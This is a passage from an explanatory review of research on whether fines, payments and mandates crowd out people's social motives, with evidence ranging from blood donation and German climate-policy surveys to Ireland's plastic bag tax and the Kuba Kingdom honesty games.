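Titmuss, whose work on blood donation started much of this debate, compared the paid system then common in the United States with the unpaid British one. He argued that payment would attract poorer donors, who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis and had a reason to hide it. He also argued that it would drive away people who gave out of altruism. Only the second claim is about crowding out, because the first is about who responds to money and could be true even if nobody's values changed.

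Early studies seemed to support him. In surveys and laboratory experiments, people often said they would be less willing to give blood for a reward. But *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a 2016 review published by IZA World of Labor, reports that in field studies in several countries, rewards such as T-shirts, gift cards and time off work increased blood donations without attracting a larger share of unsuitable donors. After the rewards ended, donors gave no less than they had before the rewards were offered.

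The last finding matters most here because the Haifa fine failed the same test. The test is also fairly demanding, because donations could dip after a reward ends even if everyone remained as generous as before. In a study of American Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio, some donors moved their donations to times and places where they would get a reward, and people who bring a donation forward have less to give in the following weeks.

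The results of a single successful blood drive can exaggerate the benefit of rewards. Part of the extra blood collected at Ohio drives that offered rewards would otherwise have gone to neighboring drives. The total supply may still have increased, but by less than the increase at those drives.

The field studies don't refute everything Titmuss feared. Most of them tested gifts, and donors may see a T-shirt as thanks but cash as a wage. At many blood drives, everyone who turns up receives the reward, including people whose blood the organizers cannot use, so donors gain nothing by lying about their health. This removes the danger in Titmuss's first claim. A hospital that paid cash for each usable pint would give donors a reason to lie, and the success of gifts does not show that such payments are safe.

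IZA World of Labor attributes the conflict between the two sets of studies mainly to their methods. People surveyed about a noble act may want to appear noble, while donors at an ordinary blood drive don't know they are being studied. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the gap between intentions and behavior in Sweden. But the surveys often asked about unfamiliar payments, whereas many of the real donors were used to receiving small gifts. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from differences in the rewards rather than from how honestly people answered.

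### Payments for conservation

Governments and charities pay farmers and others to conserve the natural resources they use. These programs often run out of money, so it is important to know whether people keep conserving after the payments stop. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of experiments that imitate this situation. In these experiments, 2,894 real resource users played games in which they made 44,540 decisions about how much to conserve.

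On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted, and people did not conserve less after the payments stopped. The payments worked better when the players benefited from conservation than when outsiders did. Who benefited did not appear to affect conservation after the payments ended.

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different places, as with the Saudi and American investors who reacted differently to the same penalty. The authors also question how well the games measure crowding out and how far the results apply outside them. The players are real resource users, but the situation is artificial, and the payment usually starts and stops within a single session. A farmer who has received a check every year for a decade may react differently when the checks stop. The meta-analysis therefore weakens the case for expecting damage from conservation payments,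 but it cannot show that long programs do no damage.

### Which results get published

If researchers and journals prefer some results to others, a summary of published studies will be wrong. Suppose a payment has no effect, but only clearly positive results get published. A precise study with a standard error of 0.02 needs an estimate of about 0.04 to be statistically significant, while a rough one with a standard error of 0.1 needs about 0.2. The published studies will all appear to show that the payment works, and the roughest will show the largest effects. This pattern is a warning sign of selective publication. Researchers can also extend the trend to a standard error of zero to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

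Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, applied this and several more sophisticated methods to 1,568 estimates from 44 economics experiments. The experiments tested whether money improves performance in activities ranging from schoolwork and games to giving blood. They found a clear bias toward positive results. After they corrected for it, the average effect was close to zero in field experiments. In laboratory experiments it was 0.07, barely large enough to count as small, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

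Crowding out is one possible explanation for this, since something must be canceling the attraction of the money, but the authors offer others. Thinking about a reward may distract people from the task, and experimenters may measure performance badly. They also point out that the usual theory predicts crowding out only for tasks people enjoy, whereas they found weak effects almost everywhere.

The scale they use can also make useful policies look negligible. It is a partial correlation, t/√(t² + df), where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations. The $20 payment for a third vaccine dose in Sweden raised uptake from 32 to 45 percent but scores only about 0.08. The lasting gain of 8.6 points scores less than 0.06, which counts as negligible. A corrected average near zero is therefore compatible with some payments being well worth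 making.

The bias that Cala and colleagues found may not apply to research on crowding out, where surprising results may be easier to publish. If other researchers had fined late parents in 1998 and found that lateness fell, few people would have wanted to read about it. The Swedish researchers reduced this risk by registering their main analyses in advance, so they could not choose among outcomes after seeing the results. The day-care studies were not registered in advance, although the follow-up partly makes up for this.

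### Why the fine and the payments may differ

The Haifa fine and the vaccination payments differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to identify a single cause. One difference is that a parent who paid 10 shekels could feel that they had settled their debt to the center, while someone who turned down 200 kronor for a vaccination had not paid for the right to refuse it. The offer did not release them from any duty they already felt to get vaccinated. The closest equivalent to the Haifa fine would be a small charge for staying unvaccinated, which is different from a legal mandate. The equivalent of the Swedish payment would be a discount for parents who were always on time.

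Incentives also have more opportunity to do lasting damage with late pick-ups than with vaccinations. Parents decide every afternoon whether to hurry, and each late pick-up that passes without trouble makes the next one easier. A vaccination takes a few minutes and cannot be undone, so even if a payment weakened someone's sense of duty, the effect could show up only months later, when the next dose became available.

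What people learned from the incentive may be the most important difference. The contract in Haifa did not cover lateness, so parents were unsure of the consequences until they learned from the fine that lateness was cheap. Swedes in 2021 had already heard a great deal about the vaccine, so they learned little from being offered a payment. This would also explain why payments seem to cause more suspicion among people who distrust the vaccine, and why Comerford worries about paying people to take a new one. If so, the size of an incentive would matter less than what people already know when it is introduced.

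This explanation fits the evidence, but no one designed these experiments to test it. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centers start the year by announcing a large late fee that grows with the length of the delay, and that few parents there seem to be late. This does not distinguish between their two explanations, because a high enough price would deter parents under either. A better test would keep the fine at 10 shekels and add a warning that a child could lose their place if the parents were persistently late. The warning should prevent the rise in lateness if parents in Haifa had simply learned that nothing worse than a fine would happen. If they had instead come to see the teacher's time as a service for sale, lateness should still rise, up to the point where they risked losing the place.

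## Surveys on compensation and legal mandates

A town that hosts a nuclear waste site bears the risk while the whole country benefits, so economists usually propose paying its residents. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this remedy in Switzerland for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked 305 residents whether they would accept a site in their community, and 50.8 percent said yes. When they repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the host community, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports a smaller drop, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, in a second survey of 206 residents. The amount made no difference, even at $8,700 per person, so the effect looks like categorical crowding.

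Frey and Oberholzer-Gee checked two other explanations. Residents might have refused in the hope of getting more, so interviewers made a higher offer to those who had turned down the first, and almost all of them refused again. The money might also have convinced residents that the site was dangerous, but few said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk. Neither check is conclusive, because residents holding out for more could refuse twice, and people may be alarmed that a government offers any money at all.

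Question order is another weakness. The same people answered both questions, and some may have grown suspicious when only the second offered money.

### Payments for power lines

Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, avoided this problem by asking each person only one version of the question. Germany needs new high-voltage lines to carry electricity from north to south, and residents along the routes often object. Simora asked Germans to imagine a referendum on an overhead line close to their homes. All of them read that the energy transition depended on expanding the grid.

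A random third of them received no offer. Another third read that every household would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year. The rest read that the community would receive the same sum per household and would have to spend it on conservation, as German law requires. Without those who abstained or were undecided, 6,568 people voted:

| Yearly payment per household | In favor if the community is paid | In favor if households are paid |
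|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Payments to the community made no detectable difference to support. Personal offers of €100 and €250 reduced it by about 5 percentage points, while the drop at €500 could be due to chance. Even the largest of these effects is small next to the 26-point fall in the first Swiss survey. When Simora left out city residents, who are unlikely ever to face such a vote, none of the personal offers had a statistically significant effect. But the drop grew when Simora left out people who were unsure how they would really vote. The published version, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (Simora, Frondel and Vance, 2020), concludes only that personal payments "may have a negative effect".

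An earlier version, Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, adapts a model by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee to explain how a payment could reduce support. A resident chooses a level of support s to maximize

u = p(s)(b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here p(s) is the chance that the line gets built, b is the resident's benefit from it, e is the harm it does them and r is the payment. The term m(s, r) is the resident's intrinsic motivation to help, and c(s) is the cost of giving support. A larger payment increases support only if

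p′(s) + m_sr > 0

The first term is how much a little more support raises the chance of construction. The second is how much the payment changes the intrinsic motivation to give that support, which is negative under crowding out. In a real referendum a single vote hardly affects the outcome, so the first term is close to zero and even slight crowding out would make the payment counterproductive. People answering a survey may imagine that the decision is theirs, in which case the payment should influence their answers more.

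Simora also asked people who voted no after receiving an offer why they did so. More than half did not want to spoil the landscape, and only 10 percent thought the offer was too low, so they were probably not holding out for more money. About 37 percent took the offer as a sign that the line would do harm. This suspicion was equally common whether the money was meant for the community or for households, yet only the household offers clearly reduced support. Other factors may therefore have contributed, but support differed by only about 3 points on average between the two kinds of offer, and Simora concludes that the causes are hard to separate.

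### Measuring willingness under a mandate

Once the police enforce a rule, most people follow it, so their behavior no longer shows whether they do so willingly. During Germany's first lockdown, the economist Katrin Schmelz therefore asked 4,799 Germans how they would feel about following measures against COVID-19 with and without enforcement. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) covers five measures: using a contact-tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask.

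For each measure, people rated from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully) how much they would agree to do it themselves if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. Someone who answers 3 to the first question and 1 to the second is control-averse by 2 points. A higher answer to the second question than to the first counts as crowding in.

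Schmelz wanted to know whether people would be comfortable with the act itself, and deliberately did not ask whether they supported the policy or would obey it. A commuter may favor a ban on cars in the city center because it would clean the air, and still hate giving up their own car. Most Germans would presumably say they obey the law, including those who would do so only to escape a fine.

The government strongly recommends the act even in the voluntary version, so a drop in agreement measures how enforcement affects people who already know what the government wants them to do. The comparison doesn't include a case in which the government makes no recommendation.

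### The German Covid surveys

Average agreement was about the same with and without enforcement for masks and travel limits, and lower under enforcement for the other three measures. There was good reason to expect enforcement to raise agreement, because a mandate assures conditional cooperators that others will do their part. For the app, 51 percent answered 3 or 4 if it was voluntary and 29 percent if it was compulsory. Forty percent were control-averse about the app, and only 12 percent agreed more under enforcement.

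People who distrusted the government were more control-averse. Less obviously, so were people who thought most others could be trusted. Schmelz suggests that people who expect their neighbors to do the right thing anyway see a mandate as an insult to their neighbors and themselves.

Within six weeks of the app's launch in June 2020, downloads reached about 37 percent of the phones that could run it, close to the 36 percent of survey respondents who had fully agreed to use it voluntarily. This match depends on counting only those who answered 4, since adding those who answered 3 would have given a forecast of 51 percent. The comparison also uses totals, so it cannot show that the people who agreed were the ones who downloaded the app. According to Schmelz and Bowles, later waves of the survey also predicted voluntary vaccination well. None of this tests the answers about enforcement, because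 Germany never made the app compulsory.

Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 people in the spring of 2020 and again in the autumn. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination fell from 44 to 28 percent, even though daily infections had risen about fifteenfold. Agreement to voluntary vaccination hardly changed and was still about two thirds in the autumn, so doubts about the vaccine cannot explain the fall.

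A mandate cannot have caused it either, because people had only heard one discussed when they turned against the idea. No vaccine was available yet, and the government had endorsed voluntary vaccination throughout.

Schmelz and Bowles questioned the same people twice, and also found that those who lost trust in public institutions tended to turn against compulsory vaccination. But this link was less than a third as strong as the correlation between trust and agreement across different people at a single date. Much of that correlation must therefore come from other differences between trusting and distrustful people. Lost trust also cannot explain the overall fall in agreement, since average trust remained high.

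Enforcement may also make other people's behavior less persuasive. A hesitant person who sees a neighbor choose to get vaccinated learns that the neighbor thinks the vaccine is safe, but learns much less if the neighbor was required to get it. In Schmelz and Bowles's model, which builds on their survey, willingness to be vaccinated therefore spreads more slowly under a mandate. They still see a use for mandates where too few people would get vaccinated voluntarily to end the pandemic.

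*Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (2022) returns to the dilemma. A government that imposes a mandate after promising not to may lose the trust of those who must comply, but one that does too little against the virus may lose the trust of the vaccinated majority.

### Five limits on how people live

In April 2022, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) asked 3,306 Germans the same pair of questions about climate policy. The five limits were a maximum living-room temperature of 21°C (70°F), eating less meat, not driving in city centers, not taking short flights, and avoiding products with a large carbon footprint. The survey took place after Russia invaded Ukraine but before Germany's energy crisis and its public argument about heat pumps began.

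Most people agreed with all five limits if they were voluntary. Enforcement reduced agreement with each of them, and the answers about room temperature show how sharply:

| Living room at most 21°C | If voluntary | If enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agree (4) | 43% | 15% |
| Agree (3 or 4) | 63% | 25% |
| Do not agree at all (0) | 11% | 43% |

Schmelz and Bowles call the average drop in agreement, measured in scale points, the "cost of control." It was 52 percent greater for the five climate limits than for the five Covid measures, with a margin of error from 40 to 65 percent. The exact figure depends on which measures they compared. The Covid list includes masks, which were a small burden for most people and which Germans had worn for two years. A list of only vaccination and the tracing app would have been harder for the climate limits to exceed.

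People who believed that a limit would help the climate agreed with it more and were usually less control-averse, but the belief made little difference to control aversion over limits on meat and room temperature. Schmelz and Bowles suspect that people react to intrusions on their body and home before considering whether the rule makes sense. The lack of good substitutes may matter too. Limits on short flights provoked the fewest control-averse answers, perhaps because Germans can take a train instead.

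The best predictor of control aversion was the feeling that the mandate restricted one's freedom. The share of people who felt this at least weakly ranged from 25 percent for short flights to 48 percent for meat. Those who felt no restriction were much less control-averse, and for masks and travel limits they agreed more with enforcement than without it.

Schmelz and Bowles warn that people's opposition to a rule may shape their beliefs about whether it works and leaves them free, rather than the other way around. A keen driver who cares about the climate has a reason to believe that car bans achieve nothing, because that belief lets them oppose a ban with a clear conscience. A government might find it difficult to persuade this driver that bans work, and succeeding might not change how the driver feels about their car.

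The researchers did randomly vary how the policy was presented, which governments can control. Some people read a text emphasizing that enforcement would stop others from free riding. Others read that limiting one's carbon footprint is a shared moral duty, so a ban would express common values. Neither text noticeably changed agreement or control aversion. This is discouraging for Bowles's idea that a better message can keep an incentive from failing, though a few sentences in an online survey are a weak substitute for a public campaign by people citizens trust.

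In an interview with Mother Jones (2026), Bowles suggested making harmful activities more expensive, arguing that "people don't feel like they are being controlled by a higher price". The survey provides no evidence for this claim because it covered only recommendations and enforced limits.

### Whether a lower answer means weaker values

The drop in agreement could reflect dislike of inspections rather than the crowding out of green values, which is how Schmelz and Bowles interpret it. For example, a woman who keeps her living room at 19°C for the sake of the climate might fully agree with a voluntary limit of 21°C but answer 1 when the limit is enforced, because she does not want an inspector in her home. If the limit became law, she would still keep the room at 19°C, for the same reason as before.

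The researchers try to rule this out by asking about the act rather than the policy. But they describe the act together with a government that bans something and checks compliance, and people are unlikely to separate the act from the policy as neatly as the researchers do.

One finding seems to favor the interpretation in terms of values, but the scale alone could produce it. People who described themselves as more altruistic agreed more with voluntary limits but were also more control-averse, as the models of crowding out predict. However, answers cannot go below 0. If enforcement would lower everyone's agreement by 2 points, an altruist falls from 4 to 2, while a less public-spirited person who started at 1 can fall only to 0. The altruist then looks twice as control-averse, although both dislike the rule equally. This is a serious possibility because 43 percent of answers about an enforced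 temperature limit were 0.

Another difficulty is that the German respondents had to guess how they would feel about enforcement, because none of the five climate limits had been imposed on them in the form the survey described. The repeated laboratory games on control suggest that people may predict their own reactions poorly.

The order and pairing of the questions do not seem to have caused the effect. In an earlier Covid survey, Schmelz and Bowles gave some people only the voluntary version and others only the enforced one, and got similar results. On this point, their evidence is stronger than the Swiss survey on nuclear waste.

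The climate survey was also conducted only once, so it cannot show whether agreement would recover after a limit ended. In the model of electric cars, that recovery determines whether a temporary ban succeeds. Schmelz and Bowles point out that control aversion towards Covid measures persisted through two years of the pandemic, and they see no sign that people get used to mandates. But a stable dislike of being controlled is different from a lasting loss of concern for others. This dislike may even be a fixed preference, which a conventional economist could count as a drawback of a mandate without assuming that the mandate changed anyone's preferences.

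For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a mandate makes people resent being controlled or care less about the climate. People who resent a limit on room temperature will be tempted to turn up the heating when nobody is checking, and they may vote against the government that imposed it, whatever they still think about the climate. In Germany, opponents of a 2023 law that effectively banned new gas heating called it the "heating hammer", despite its exemptions and subsidies, and Mother Jones reports that the current government is trying to roll it back. But the two reactions may have different effects on behavior the mandate doesn't cover. Someone who resents inspectors may go on cycling to work and giving money to environmental groups, while someone who cares less about the climate would do less of both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track such behavior before and after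 a real mandate.

### Green investing and support for climate laws

Critics of green investing have a different worry about crowding out, which is that people who put their savings into a climate-friendly fund will feel they have done their part and stop supporting laws that would achieve more. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) tested this shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The researchers offered people the chance to invest in such a fund, then measured their support for regulation by their voting intentions and how much they donated to political causes.

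The offer did not reduce support. A repeat of the experiment in the United Kingdom gave similar results, and the estimates were precise enough to reject crowding out and suggest a little crowding in. The researchers preregistered the experiment. Donations also cost the donor something, so they are better evidence of what people care about than a rating from 0 to 4.

Bowles told Mother Jones that ethical commitments are "very fragile" and "easily destroyed". The Swiss and British participants kept theirs in at least this test, in which nobody threatened their freedom. They could decline the offer to invest, so the result is not evidence that a ban would also leave such commitments intact. It does suggest that a government can promote green funds without losing voters' support for climate laws.

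## Policies in force and long exposure to institutions

Governments apply some incentives to whole populations for years, with higher stakes than experiments can offer. But governments usually change several things at once and seldom leave a comparison group unaffected. When such a policy has a surprising effect, changed values are only one possible explanation, along with price, convenience, anger and bargaining.

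Many incentives work much as economists expect. In an example from Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, former convicts in Italy committed fewer crimes when they faced longer sentences for reoffending. Ireland's tax on plastic bags, Boston's limit on firefighters' sick days and Norway's fines for delayed hospital discharges attracted attention because their effects were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often incentives change people's values.

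### Ireland's tax on plastic bags

On March 4, 2002, Irish shops began charging a 15-cent tax on each plastic bag. Before then, retailers had given away an estimated 1.2 billion bags, according to a statement in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2005).

The government presented the tax as a measure against litter. Bags made up 5 percent of Ireland's litter, according to IEEP, a European environmental policy institute, and people could see them caught in bare trees and hedges every winter. *Free carrier bags a thing of the past*, a trade press report from the day the tax began, quotes environment minister Noel Dempsey condemning the "insatiable use of free plastic bags". An advertising campaign accompanied the tax. The revenue goes to an environmental fund, and ACR+, a network of local authorities, reports that administration takes only 3 percent of the revenue.

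Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007), in *The most popular tax in Europe*, report that bag use fell by about 90 percent. The tax receipts support this. BBC News' *Irish bag tax hailed success* (2002) reported that the tax had raised 3.5 million euros in its first five months, which at 15 cents each is about 23 million bags. If the 1.2 billion free bags were a year's supply, shops would previously have handed out 500 million in five months. Bag use would then have fallen by about 95 percent, or somewhat less if shops still owed some of the tax. Surveys cited in MARLISCO's *The Plastic Bag Levy (Ireland)* also found fewer bags on beaches, with 17.7 per 500 meters in 2000 and 5.5 in 2002.

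The tax seems to have changed attitudes as well as the price of plastic bags. *Motivated by a Tax, Irish Spurn Plastic Bags* (2008) reports that within a year nearly everyone had bought reusable cloth bags, and that carrying a plastic one had become as unacceptable as wearing a fur coat. The tax also became so popular that, according to ACR+, removing it would have been politically damaging.

However, price and convenience could explain most of the fall in bag use. A household that used ten bags a week would have paid 78 euros a year in tax, which it could avoid by keeping a few cloth bags in the car, so even someone who cared nothing about litter had a reason to switch. Charging for bags also makes shoppers decide whether they want one, which they rarely do when a cashier packs the shopping into free bags. Nobody knows how far use would have fallen under separability, so the fall is not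 evidence of either crowding in or crowding out.

A maker of bin liners reported that its sales rose substantially after the tax began, because people had been using free shopping bags to line their bins. Those households replaced one kind of plastic with another, which is consistent with responding to the price. But they could still have come to care more about the countryside, since the campaign was about litter and a liner in a bin is not litter.

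Ireland's plastic bag tax and the Haifa day-care fine both put a small price on something that had been free, but they had opposite results. One explanation is Bowles's argument about messages. The Irish government gave a public reason for its tax and spent the money on the environment, while the money from the fine went to the owner of the day-care center. But Irish shoppers could also change their behavior much more easily, because a cloth bag is a cheap substitute for a plastic one, while parents stuck at work have nothing comparable.

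### Boston's limit on firefighters' sick days

In a 2014 draft, Bowles describes how Boston's fire commissioner noticed that firefighters often called in sick on Mondays and Fridays. On December 1, 2001, the commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick days with a limit of 15 a year, docking the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as a year earlier. The commissioner canceled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles suggests that many felt insulted, or gave up an ethic of serving the public even when injured or unwell.

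Other sources describe the new policy very differently. According to the Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Time for Drug Testing for Firefighters* (2008), the union won the 15 sick days in contract negotiations. Firefighters could save up to 240 days, and each immediately received six days for every year of service, so someone with 20 years in the department started with 120. In the summer of 2003, Firehouse, a trade news site, reported that the contract had provided paid sick days "for the first time in the department's history".

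These accounts conflict over what the firefighters had before. Perhaps the department had paid sick firefighters without counting the days, and the contract turned this practice into a formal entitlement. Firefighters might then have begun to think of the 15 days as theirs to use, whether or not they were ill. This change in how they saw sick leave would resemble the one Gneezy and Rustichini suspected among parents in Haifa, except that it would have come from a generous benefit instead of a penalty.

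The contract also made it easy for firefighters to take a sick day when they weren't ill. In *McLaughlin v. Boston Fire Department*, a later disciplinary case, the Massachusetts Civil Service Commission found that from 2001 to 2010 firefighters needed a doctor's note only if they missed two shifts in a row, so they could miss Christmas Day without one. If the department was stricter before 2001, the looser rule could explain the increase without any change in values.

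Anger may have contributed, since the contract followed bitter negotiations and the commissioner then took away the bonuses. But anger is an odd explanation for the absences on the first Christmas, when the firefighters had just won the sick-leave bank and pay rises averaging 21.5 percent over four years. A comparison with a single earlier year is also weak evidence, because holiday absences can vary a lot. Firefighters called in sick for 122 shifts on one Memorial Day, compared with 69 a year earlier (Firehouse, *122 Boston Firefighters Called in Sick on Memorial Day*).

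The city and the union had reasons to describe the absences differently. The department's overtime bill rose from $9.5 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $14 million in 2003. City officials blamed firefighters who called in sick when they wanted a day off, while union officials said that the illnesses were real and that the city had underestimated the cost of the contract. When the city opened new contract talks in September 2003, it promised to change "a new sick leave benefit", according to Firehouse's *Sick Day Abuses In Boston Focus Of Fire Talks* (2003).

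Bowles suspects that a larger penalty would have worked. Boston eventually chose closer checks. From 2010 it could demand medical evidence from anyone with ten undocumented absences in a year, and between 2015 and 2017 it disciplined about 200 employees for exceeding ten. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes themselves call accounts like the Boston story anecdotal, and given the terms of the contract, the story should not count as evidence that a penalty destroyed a sense of duty.

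### Norwegian fines for delayed discharges

Patients who no longer need hospital treatment sometimes remain in hospital beds because no nursing home is ready to take them, a problem known as bed-blocking. Norwegian municipalities are responsible for long-term care, and one large hospital fined them when their patients stayed too long.

*Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2010) studied fines for bed-blocking using a change in the areas served by two large hospitals. The change moved some care providers from a hospital that used the fines to one that did not. Bed-blocking fell after the move, although it should have risen if the fines had worked as intended.

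A low fine alone can explain why delays do not fall, but not why they are longer with the fine than without it. Suppose a day in a nursing home costs a municipality 2,000 kroner and the fine for an extra day in hospital is 1,500. A municipality that cares only about money would leave the patient in hospital and pay the fine, but it would be even more willing to do so if there were no fine.

Crowding out could explain it. The officials and managers who arrange care don't pay the fine themselves, so the cost may hardly affect them. But they may feel less guilty about a delay once their municipality is paying for it. They may also resent the hospital for the fine, or infer from it that nothing worse will happen, as parents in Haifa may have done.

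Following the same care providers from one hospital to the other removes differences between municipalities but not between hospitals, and the two hospitals may also have differed in other ways. Discharges can be late because of delays inside the hospital, or because a patient is waiting for an assessment, funding or housing. If the hospital without fines organized its discharges better, bed-blocking would have fallen after the move even if the fines had never affected anyone's motives. A hospital may also introduce fines because it already has a serious problem with delays.

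If the fines did weaken a sense of duty, it seems to have recovered once they no longer applied, which suggests state-dependent preferences. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after their fine ended, but they were still dealing with the same owner, whereas the Norwegian care providers were dealing with a different hospital. The providers might have been careful there because they valued the relationship, or because they did not know how the hospital would react to delays.

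### What can outlast a policy

A policy can leave people with new habits or new beliefs about one another, as well as new values. Suppose Ireland abolished its bag tax and shops began giving bags away again. How shoppers behaved would depend on what the tax had changed:

| What the tax changed | Behavior after the tax ended |
|---|---|
| Only the price | Shoppers take free bags again, at the latest when their cloth bags wear out |
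| Habits | They bring their own bags until something disrupts the routine |
| Beliefs about what others think | They bring their own bags until they see enough people taking free ones |
| Values | They bring their own bags even when nobody can see, and may litter less in general |

For the first few months, shoppers might behave in much the same way in all four cases, but they would have endogenous preferences only in the last. Counting bags at the checkout would not be enough to identify that case. Researchers could look at home deliveries, where neighbors cannot see the bags, or at whether the same people dropped less litter of other kinds.

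The wage experiments by Gächter and colleagues showed that beliefs are hard to rule out as an explanation even in a laboratory. When a country lives under a policy for decades, people also learn what to expect from officials and neighbors, and shops and employers adapt their practices. With longer exposure, values have more time to change, but so do these expectations and practices.

### Descendants of the Kuba Kingdom

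In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), Lowes, Nunn and colleagues tried to isolate values by testing people in private, far from the institutions under which their ancestors had lived. In the early seventeenth century, an outsider named Shyaam united villages and small chieftaincies in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The resulting Kuba Kingdom had taxes, police, a professional bureaucracy and courts with juries and several levels of appeal.

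The Lele lived on the other side of the Kasai river and never had a centralized state. They and the groups at the center of the kingdom, the "central Kuba", had migrated to the region together about two centuries before Shyaam. They spoke related languages and traced their descent to the same mythical ancestor. Lowes and colleagues therefore assume that the two peoples had similar values before the kingdom formed, and that which of them lived under it depended on geography rather than character.

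Two predictions about their descendants were plausible. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people who live under a state come to obey its rules from inner conviction. In a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, parents care about how their children act, so a state that enforces good behavior gives them less reason to teach it. If the police will stop a child from cheating anyway, teaching the child to dislike cheating is wasted effort.

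In 2013 and 2014, the researchers tested 499 people in the city of Kananga, about 300 kilometers by road from the Kuba capital. Eighty were Kuba, 44 were Lele, and the rest belonged to other groups in the region. They all lived in Kananga, so differences in local law enforcement could not easily explain differences in their behavior.

Each player sat alone in a tent with thirty 100-franc bills, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, the player silently decided which color stood for them and which for someone else, such as another resident or the provincial government. The roll then determined who should get the next bill. Only the player knew which color they had chosen, so nobody could catch an individual cheating. Honest players would give away about half of the 3,000 francs on average, but the actual players gave away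 an average of 1,002.

In another game, players divided ten bills between themselves and a partner, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They again handled the money alone, so they could pocket some before making the offer. The table shows the difference between the Kuba and others in both games, adjusted for age, sex and the year of the test.

| Comparison | People | Francs given away in the die game | Francs missing from the division game |
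|---|---|---|---|
| Kuba and everyone else | 499 | −88 | +58 |
| Central Kuba and Lele | 105 | −165 | +140 |
| Bushong and Lele | 82 | −210 | +151 |

Kuba players gave away about one bill fewer than everyone else in the die game, and the central Kuba gave away between one and two fewer than the Lele. All six differences are statistically significant, but the smaller samples make the estimates imprecise. The gap of 165 francs, for example, could plausibly be as small as 26 or as large as 304. The figures for missing money depend on few people. Eight of the 80 Kuba (10 percent) stole in at least one round, compared with about 16 of the 419 others (3.8 percent).

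The Bushong, in the last row, were the kingdom's core people and held a disproportionate share of government posts, so they were the most likely to regard its institutions as legitimate. The table shows no sign that they cheated less than other Kuba, though one would expect them to if resentment of the state had caused the cheating.

The die game measures values better than most evidence from real policies, because players had no punishment to fear and no partner whose response they needed to predict. The division game measures them less well, because a player who expected the partner to reject the offer could steal to be sure of getting some money. Even in the die game, though, someone might cheat because they believe everybody does.

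A more basic problem is that there was only one Kuba Kingdom. Testing more people would estimate the difference between Kuba and Lele descendants more precisely, but it would not show that the state caused it, because the two peoples had four centuries to diverge for other reasons. Lowes and colleagues checked several of these, including migration, the geography of ancestral villages, present income and treatment by colonial and later governments, and found no evidence that they explained the results. Players' behavior also varied with circumstances unrelated to ancestry. People tested in 2014 gave away 182 francs more than those tested in 2013, twice the difference between the Kuba and everyone else.

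The researchers also asked parents what children should learn. Kuba parents attached less importance than other parents to obedience and following rules, but about the same importance to imagination and originality, which a state does not enforce. Tabellini's model predicts this pattern. If the state did cause the Kuba results, they may therefore not come from the kind of crowding out that Bowles describes, in which people feel insulted or start to see a duty as something they can buy. In Tabellini's model, parents rely on the courts to enforce rules that they would otherwise have to teach their children to follow.

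Weaker personal norms may have mattered little while the courts worked. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who compared the two peoples, wrote that the Bushong produced more and lived better than the Lele, who had more quarrels and violence. Weaker norms become a bigger problem where the state can no longer enforce its rules, or where nobody is watching, as in the tent.

Other studies have found that better institutions are associated with more socially useful values. Lowes and colleagues suggest that this may be because values shape institutions, since people who already respect rules are more likely to build a strong state. Their results fit this explanation. The Kuba appear less honest when compared with the Lele than when compared with everyone else, and earlier differences in values should have less effect on the comparison with the Lele. But Lowes and colleagues accept that the Kuba Kingdom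 may not be typical, and that they cannot separate the effects of its courts from those of its police or taxes.

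## Experiments on incentives that strengthen social motives

Bowles proposes countering crowding out by keeping the incentive and changing what people take it to mean. Researchers have, for example, presented a penalty as part of a shared duty, let people vote on it, or paid in goods instead of cash. Some of these designs have produced crowding in, but few have worked every time.

### A duty backed by a weak penalty

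A law usually combines an obligation to do something with a penalty for disobeying. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, isolated the effect of the obligation by changing what the rule required while keeping the financial incentive the same.

In one experiment, 108 Italian students played a public goods game in groups of six. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to each member of the group. The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, but students could give less. Each had a one-in-twelve chance of being inspected. An inspected student paid 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and received 1.2 for every token above it.

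Inspections therefore made each contributed token worth an extra 0.1 on average, whatever the minimum was. A contributor got back only 0.4 tokens for each token given, so a selfish student would have given nothing under any of the rules. But students gave 8.3 tokens with no minimum and 9.4 with a minimum of 4. Only the minimum of 16 clearly raised contributions, to 15.1 tokens.

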